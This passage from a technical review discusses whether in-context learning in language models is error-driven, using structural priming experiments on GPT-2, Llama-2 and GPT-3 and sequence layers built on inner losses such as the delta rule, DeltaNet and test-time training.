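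The inverse frequency effect should produce a negative slope for both kinds of prime. As the verb's prepositional bias increases, a prepositional prime becomes less surprising and raises the probability of a prepositional target by less, while a double-object prime becomes more surprising and lowers that probability by more.

As a check, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on single primes, a process that certainly uses gradient descent. Both slopes were negative, but only the slope for double-object primes was clearly different from zero. The slopes below are for primes placed in the prompt instead. An asterisk marks p < 0.05, and "pronoun" means the recipient is a word like "him" rather than a noun.

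| Model | Parameters | Prepositional prime, pronoun | Double-object prime, pronoun | Prepositional prime, noun | Double-object prime, noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 million | 0.011 | −0.007 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 medium | 302 million | −0.013 | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.035 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 0.011 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Llama-2 7B | 6.5 billion | −0.020 | −0.086* | −0.026 | −0.111 |
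| Llama-2 7B chat | 6.5 billion | −0.012 | −0.095* | −0.013 | −0.102 |
| Llama-2 13B | 13 billion | −0.059* | −0.099* | −0.066 | −0.177* |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 175 billion | −0.078* | −0.078* | −0.064 | −0.145* |

(The paper's confidence intervals carry the label 95 percent, but judging by its standard errors they are 99 percent intervals, so the p-values are a better guide.)

All the models showed ordinary priming, but none of the GPT-2 models showed a reliable inverse frequency effect. The effect appears in Llama-2, mainly for double-object primes, and is most consistent in GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, and more so in larger models. The trend with scale comes mostly from the difference between GPT-2 and the other models, since GPT-3's slopes are not consistently steeper than those of a Llama-2 model less than a tenth its size.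 The three families also differ in their training data.

The effect is moderate. In GPT-3, with pronouns, the prepositional share is about 0.08 lower for a verb that always takes the prepositional structure than for one that never does. For a verb with no prepositional bias, the fitted difference between the two kinds of prime is 0.18.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) also reports an inverse frequency effect linked to verb preference in recent language models. A chapter on the same question in the thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) examines individual sentence pairs instead of averages, and finds that the surprisal of the prime and the preference of its verb both predict how strong the priming is.

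### Explanations without an error signal

Part of the slope could be an artefact of the design. The prime and the target never share a verb, so a prime verb with a strong prepositional bias is missing from the targets that follow it. If the targets come evenly from the other 21 verbs, their average prepositional bias falls by 1/21, or about 0.048, for each unit of bias in the prime verb. This would produce a negative slope even if the primes had no effect. Subtracting this artefact would roughly halve most of the significant slopes in the pronoun condition and nearly eliminate the one for prepositional primes in Llama-2 13B. But it can't explain why GPT-2 and the larger models differ, because all the models received the same sentences.

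A learner can also respond more to surprising examples without descending any loss. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a text is ordinary or was written by someone who uses the prepositional structure 90 percent of the time. A prepositional sentence multiplies the odds of the second possibility by 0.9 divided by the verb's usual rate of prepositional use. This factor is 4.5 for a verb with a rate of 20 percent and about 1.1 for one with a rate of 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, the more surprising sentence should therefore change the reader's expectations more, and the calculation uses no gradients. Zhou and colleagues take from psycholinguistics the premise that only error-driven learning produces this effect, which is too strong if "error-driven" means gradient descent.

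Attention could also produce the effect with fixed values, if later tokens attend more to surprising tokens. The value vector would then be the same for both verbs but would get more weight for the more surprising one. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from an error encoded in the value vector, because it measures only output probabilities.

If the effect does come from an error, that error could be relative to the prediction the model makes while it reads the prime rather than to the starting weights $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, so the result is compatible with the causal-order argument. But it contrasts with Gao and Gao's experiment on two-class labels, where a label that contradicted the other demonstrations hardly changed the effect of the values. A single sentence that shifts a grammatical preference may work differently from a list of labelled examples.

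A negative slope also doesn't determine which loss the error comes from. Let the prepositional structure have probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score the model adjusts. After a prepositional prime, a cross-entropy step changes $s$ in proportion to $1-p$, while a step on the squared error of the probability, $\tfrac12(1-p)^2$, changes it in proportion to $p(1-p)^2$. Both steps shrink as $p$ rises from one third to one. Below one third, the cross-entropy step keeps growing as $p$ falls, but the squared-error step shrinks. At $p = 0.01$, the cross-entropy step is close to its maximum and the squared-error step is almost zero. Verbs that almost never take one of the structures would therefore be the most informative, and the analysis would need to examine the shape of the curve, which a straight-line fit would miss.

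Zhou and colleagues say they don't know why the effect is clearer with pronouns. They suggest that models have seen more sentences with pronoun recipients, which are the more common kind in a large sample of web text, and that more data brings in-context learning closer to error-driven learning. They had predicted that the effect would grow with the amount of training data, but they tested only existing models and did not vary the data.

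### Looking for the error inside Llama

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal in the hidden states of Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They built prompts from several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the model's state at the verb of the last sentence. They averaged this state over ten prompts to get a steering vector, then added the vector to the state at the verb of a new sentence with no prompt before it. From layer 15 of Llama-2 13B onwards, vectors from prepositional prompts raised the probability of the prepositional structure for every target verb, and vectors from double-object prompts lowered it.

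The steering vectors reproduced priming, but not the inverse frequency effect. The more a prime verb favoured the prepositional structure, the more its vector pushed the model towards that structure, whereas an error signal would produce the opposite pattern. The observed pattern is closer to transient activation, or to a sum of fixed values.

The experimenters then defined a signed error for each prime as the verb's prepositional bias minus 1 if the sentence was prepositional, or minus 0 if it was double-object. They used regression to find a direction in the steering vectors that tracks this error, and moved the vectors along it. Edits from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preferences by graded amounts, as an error-driven update would. The vectors therefore contain something like an error, but adding them to the model unedited does not produce error-driven behaviour.

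This is weaker than finding an error that the model uses. The experimenters caution that the signed error depends largely on the prime's structure, so editing the error mostly means editing the structure. They also took the vectors only at the verb, before the words that reveal the sentence's structure, and suggest looking at later positions as well.

The failure to reproduce the inverse frequency effect is also hard to interpret. Each vector comes from the position of the prime verb, so it carries that verb's preference into a sentence with a different verb. This could produce the positive slope and hide a smaller, opposite effect of error. Recording states at the target verb during ordinary priming would avoid the problem, because the token at that position is never the prime verb.

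The follow-up proposes that steering vectors capture transient activation, while the error-driven part of priming may require an implicit weight update like the one in *Learning without training*. However, that update exists for any context, even one whose effect is unrelated to surprise. Explaining the inverse frequency effect would require showing that the update is larger after a surprising prime, which Zhou and colleagues did not measure.

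## Sequence layers built around a chosen inner loss

Designers build some sequence layers around an inner loss they choose. These layers read a text token by token and store what they have read in a fixed-size matrix $W$, which each token changes by a known rule. A designer can change the loss, retrain the network and compare the results.

Linear attention is the simplest case. Computed one token at a time, its update is

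$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,$$

and its output is $W_t q_t$. This is a gradient step of size 1 on the linear loss $-v_t \cdot (W k_t)$.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced this update with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is a gradient step on the squared loss $\tfrac12 \lVert v_t - W k_t \rVert^2$. Irie and Gershman describe the value as the target, the key as the input, and $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. The layer computes $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token.

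### Writing to the same key twice

Suppose that three tokens in a row have the key $(1, 0)$, with the values 3, 3 and 5, and that $W$ starts at zero. After each token, a query vector equal to the key reads out the following:

| Value written | Linear attention | Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | Delta rule, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 3.625 |

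Linear attention adds the values together. The delta rule with $\beta = 1$ makes no change at the repetition, because the error is zero, and then replaces 3 with 5. With a smaller $\beta$, the stored value moves only part of the way to the new one.

Schlag and colleagues made the change because a layer that can only add associations cannot remove an old one when the matrix is full. A matrix that reads keys with $d$ entries can store at most $d$ associations without interference, because no more than $d$ keys can be orthogonal. In their test with 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 associations.

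The two rules were tested on sequences of 40 key-value pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values, so keys often received new values. At the end of each sequence, the model had to return the latest value for one key. The sum rule failed, and the delta rule outperformed every other rule in the comparison.

Schlag and colleagues also trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss (lower is better). The delta rule reduced test perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5 in models with 40 million parameters and from 33.0 to 31.5 in models with 90 million. Ordinary transformers of these sizes scored 34.1 and 29.6. Comparing the models with and without the delta rule is close to a controlled test of the inner loss, since the rule adds only about 16,000 parameters to the smaller model and 33,000 to the larger one. Normalisation may explain some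 of the gain, because the larger delta model scored 32.1 with the output normalisation that linear transformers normally use.

When the matrix carried over from one training segment to the next instead of resetting to zero, the delta model's perplexity fell to 29.4, while the linear transformer's rose above 260.

### An error in the value position

The first delta-rule models were slow to train because the code had to process the tokens in order. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, solved this for DeltaNet, the transformer-like model built on the rule. They define a "pseudo" value vector

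$$u_t = \beta_t \Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i \cdot k_t)\Big).$$

The sum is the current prediction $W_{t-1}k_t$, so $u_t$ is the error times the learning rate. The matrix is $\sum_i u_i k_i^\top$, so DeltaNet's output is that of linear attention with $u_i$ in place of $v_i$. Some further algebra allows the tokens to be processed in chunks. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) starts from this chunked form.

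DeltaNet therefore uses real error signals where ordinary attention uses projections of tokens. This respects causal order because each error comes from a prediction based on earlier tokens.

### Comparisons at matched size

Yang and colleagues expect the squared loss to help with recall because its gradient grows with the error, whereas the gradient of the linear loss stays constant. They compared DeltaNet with gated linear attention (GLA), which uses the linear loss but lets old content decay. They trained the 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. Perplexity below is on Wikipedia text. The recall tasks are extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) and PDFs (FDA), and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), all scored by accuracy in percent.

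| Model | Perplexity | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA | Relative state size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA 340M | 28.65 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 8.1 | 128 |
| DeltaNet 340M | 29.08 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 4.5 | 128 |
| GLA 340M, convolution | 29.47 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 7.3 | 128 |
| DeltaNet 340M, convolution | 28.24 | 26.4 | 28.9 | 12.8 | 128 |
| GLA 1.3B, convolution | 17.25 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 256 |
| DeltaNet 1.3B, convolution | 16.87 | 49.5 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 128 |

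The convolution is a small extra layer that mixes each key, value and query vector with those of neighbouring tokens. The smaller DeltaNet was better on every measure with the convolution, but without it had a higher perplexity and was clearly better only on SWDE. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet had the lower perplexity but did worse on two recall tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to GLA's state being twice as large. An ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which keeps every key and value, scored 66.6 on SWDE.

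The advantage on natural text is modest and depends on the rest of the design. It is larger on synthetic tasks. DeltaNet scored 100 percent on in-context recall and GLA scored 80.8 percent, but only DeltaNet had the convolution in that test. GLA's decay also complicates the comparison, because decay is another way to clear old associations.

### Test-time training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, start from the loss and let it define the layer. The layer contains a small model $f$ with weights $W$, and every token, even at test time, provides one training example for it. The loss for a token $x_t$ is

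$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2,$$

and the layer's output is $f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$. The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$ correspond to the key, value and query projections. Ordinary training on next-token prediction sets them, so the outer loss chooses the task that the inner model has to learn. The inner model can be a linear map or a network with two layers.

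Their Theorem 1 shows that a layer with a linear $f$ and $W_0 = 0$ produces exactly the output of linear attention if every gradient is taken at $W_0$ and the step size is $\tfrac12$. The gradient for one token at zero is $-2 v_t k_t^\top$, so the steps add up to $\sum_t v_t k_t^\top$. The squared and linear losses have proportional gradients at zero, which is also why single steps are ambiguous. A layer can therefore have a squared loss in its code and behave as if it had a linear one.

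Sun and colleagues then changed the layer in stages, using models with 125 million parameters:

| Change, added to the previous ones | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to linear attention | 15.23 |
| Learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| Normalisation and a skip connection in $f$ | 14.05 |
| Gradients refer to recent weights | 12.35 |
| Learned step size | 11.99 |
| Different surrounding architecture | 11.09 |

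Learned starting weights $W_0$ turn the targets into residuals but did not lower perplexity. This is because, for a linear $f$, the residual $\theta_V x_t - W_0\theta_K x_t$ is another linear projection of the token, which linear attention could have learned as its value matrix.

The largest gain came from updating the weights after every 16 tokens instead of taking all 2,048 gradients at the initial weights. The errors then depend on the updates from earlier tokens, and a fixed projection can't reproduce that dependence. With a linear $f$ and the linear loss, the change would not have affected the weights, since the gradient doesn't depend on them. The gain is therefore good evidence that updating the errors as the text goes on helps, although the inner model was no longer purely linear at that stage.

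Sun and colleagues also checked that the inner step lowers the inner loss. In a 125-million-parameter model, one step reduced the loss on the current token, and the loss continued to fall along the sequence but never reached zero.

### Deriving many layers from one regression problem

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive most of these layers from one problem, which is to find a function $m$ that minimises

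$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \gamma_i \lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2.$$

A designer chooses the weights $\gamma_i$, the class of functions that $m$ may come from, and the algorithm used to minimize the loss. DeltaNet results from equal weights, linear functions and one gradient step per token, each starting from the previous matrix. Weights that shrink as tokens get older lead to layers with decay. Softmax attention results from a nonparametric method that averages the values of nearby keys.

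For linear functions the exact solution, given enough independent keys, is

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Linear attention keeps the first factor and replaces the second with the identity matrix, so it ignores the overlap between keys. Suppose the key $(1,0)$ comes with the value 5, and then $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the value 1. With $\beta = 1$ for the delta rule, the three methods give:

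| Method | Final weights | Read-out for the first key | Read-out for the second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (5.6, 0.8) | 5.6 | 4 |
| Delta rule | (3.8, −1.6) | 3.8 | 1 |
| Exact least squares | (5, −2.5) | 5 | 1 |

The delta rule fits the latest pair perfectly but disturbs its fit to the earlier one. Its loss covers one token at a time, so a small loss at each step doesn't guarantee a small loss over the whole text.

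The Mesa layer in *MesaNet* (2025) is designed to solve the inner problem nearly optimally at every token, while DeltaNet makes one update. In the paper's comparison table, the average score on one group of four benchmarks is 39.4 for GLA, 40.2 for DeltaNet, 40.6 for the Mesa layer and 42.2 for a transformer. The order is as expected, but the Mesa layer gains only 0.4 points over DeltaNet, and the gap should be much larger if a lower inner loss were what makes these layers good. A version of DeltaNet with decay scores slightly higher than the Mesa layer, averaging 40.8 on the same benchmarks.

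In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat the loss as one of four design choices, along with the form of the memory, the way it forgets, and the algorithm that updates it. They sort existing layers mainly into two groups: linear attention, GLA and Mamba use a dot-product (linear) loss, and DeltaNet and test-time training use squared loss.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, present linear attention as an approximation to least squares. Both descriptions give the right output, but the squared-loss version requires every gradient to be taken at the zero matrix. If each step starts from the current matrix, as in DeltaNet, squared loss gives the delta rule. The linear loss gives linear attention from any starting matrix, so Behrouz and colleagues' classification better describes how the layer changes its memory.

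Their general definition fits linear attention less well. It defines the memory as the minimiser of the loss, and the linear loss has no minimum. Decay can supply one. A layer that multiplies the old matrix by $\alpha$ before adding $v_t k_t^\top$ takes a gradient step on

$$-v_t \cdot (W k_t) + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2,$$

which is lowest at $W = v_t k_t^\top/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this matrix maps a key of length one to ten times its value, so even with a minimum the loss does not ask for the value to be reproduced.

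Behrouz and colleagues also propose losses other than the two usual ones, including some that fall between them. Their YAAD model uses the Huber loss, under which the error signal grows with the error up to a limit and then stays at a constant length. This limits how much a single extreme token can overwrite. They report better results than earlier recurrent models and, on some tasks, than transformers. YAAD also uses a two-layer network as its memory and has a forgetting mechanism, so comparing it with DeltaNet does not isolate the effect of the loss.

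### What the inner targets are

The layer takes an inner step at every token of a prompt, and the target at each step is a projection of that token's own vector, $\theta_V x_t$. Sun and colleagues call this projection the "label view" of the token, and the framework papers use the term "regression target", but it is different from the label in a demonstration. At the token "positive", the squared loss compares the token's value with what the matrix returns for its key, and does not depend on whether the model would have predicted "positive" from the review.

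As with ordinary attention, other parts of the network would have to bring the review into the label token's key. Wang and colleagues give a simpler example, the phrase "Hakuna Matata". To complete a second "Hakuna", the memory must contain a pair whose key comes from "Hakuna" and whose value comes from "Matata". A convolution can form such a pair by mixing neighbouring tokens, which may be why it helped DeltaNet so much in the recall tests. A twenty-word review is too long for a convolution to bring into the label token's key in this way.

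### Reversing the inner step

If a layer works by storing values under their keys, training should go badly when each inner step increases the loss. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, where "KV binding" means that the inner loss pairs keys with values. They retrained three models from scratch, replacing gradient descent in the inner step with gradient ascent. The models were a language model with 760 million parameters, a model that predicts new views of a scene, and an image classifier.

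| Inner step | Language, perplexity | New views, PSNR (higher is better) | Images, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Descent, with the key used as the query vector | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Gradient ascent on the inner loss worked about as well as gradient descent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop is a way to parameterise linear attention, and that these layers do not memorise associations between keys and values.

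The form of the loss makes the ascent result less surprising. All these models use the dot-product loss $-v \cdot f(k)$, which is linear in $v$. Reversing the step therefore has exactly the same effect as replacing $v$ with $-v$, and the outer training can undo that by learning a value projection with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues give this explanation themselves. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing nearly the same model. It does show that the direction of the step on this loss carries no information about the layer's purpose, because that direction depends on an arbitrary sign in the value matrix.

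They also took more inner steps at test time, with the trained weights unchanged. This usually lowered the inner loss but made both the language model and the view-prediction model worse. They attribute this to a mismatch with training, where the rest of the network had adapted to a fixed number of steps. The dot-product loss is also a poor measure of memory, because it can keep falling after the read-out has overshot the value.

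Simplifying the inner loop did little harm either. The language model reached its lowest perplexity, 15.93, when only the last layer of the inner model changed while processing the input. Removing the remaining components one by one, down to plain linear attention, raised perplexity to 16.80. Most of the increase came from removing the last component, a procedure that reshapes each gradient before the step.

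Liu and colleagues' theorem covers more cases than their experiments. For any inner loss, and any inner model with a bias-free linear last layer, the output has the form of linear attention with $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial f$ as the value. This is again the dual form of gradient descent. Under squared loss, the effective value contains the current prediction, as DeltaNet's pseudo values do. So the theorem also applies to layers that correct errors, and it doesn't show that the choice of loss is irrelevant.

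Reversing the delta rule would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues did not include it. Ascent on the squared loss, with the sign of the values already corrected, gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I + \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The layer now amplifies what it has stored under a key instead of erasing it. If the value 3 arrives three times at the same unit-length key with $\beta = 1$, the read-outs are 3, 9 and 21, whereas the delta rule would give 3 each time. Changing signs in the value matrix does not remove this growth.

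Outer training could still avoid most of the damage by making $\beta_t$ very small and the values correspondingly large. The amplification then almost disappears, leaving linear attention. A retrained model should therefore lose roughly the advantage that the delta rule has over linear attention. That advantage is the effect of the explicit squared loss on the model's behaviour. Even in DeltaNet, this inner loss specifies only how the memory changes, because the keys and values are learned through the outer loss, next-token prediction, which thereby determines what the memory is used for.
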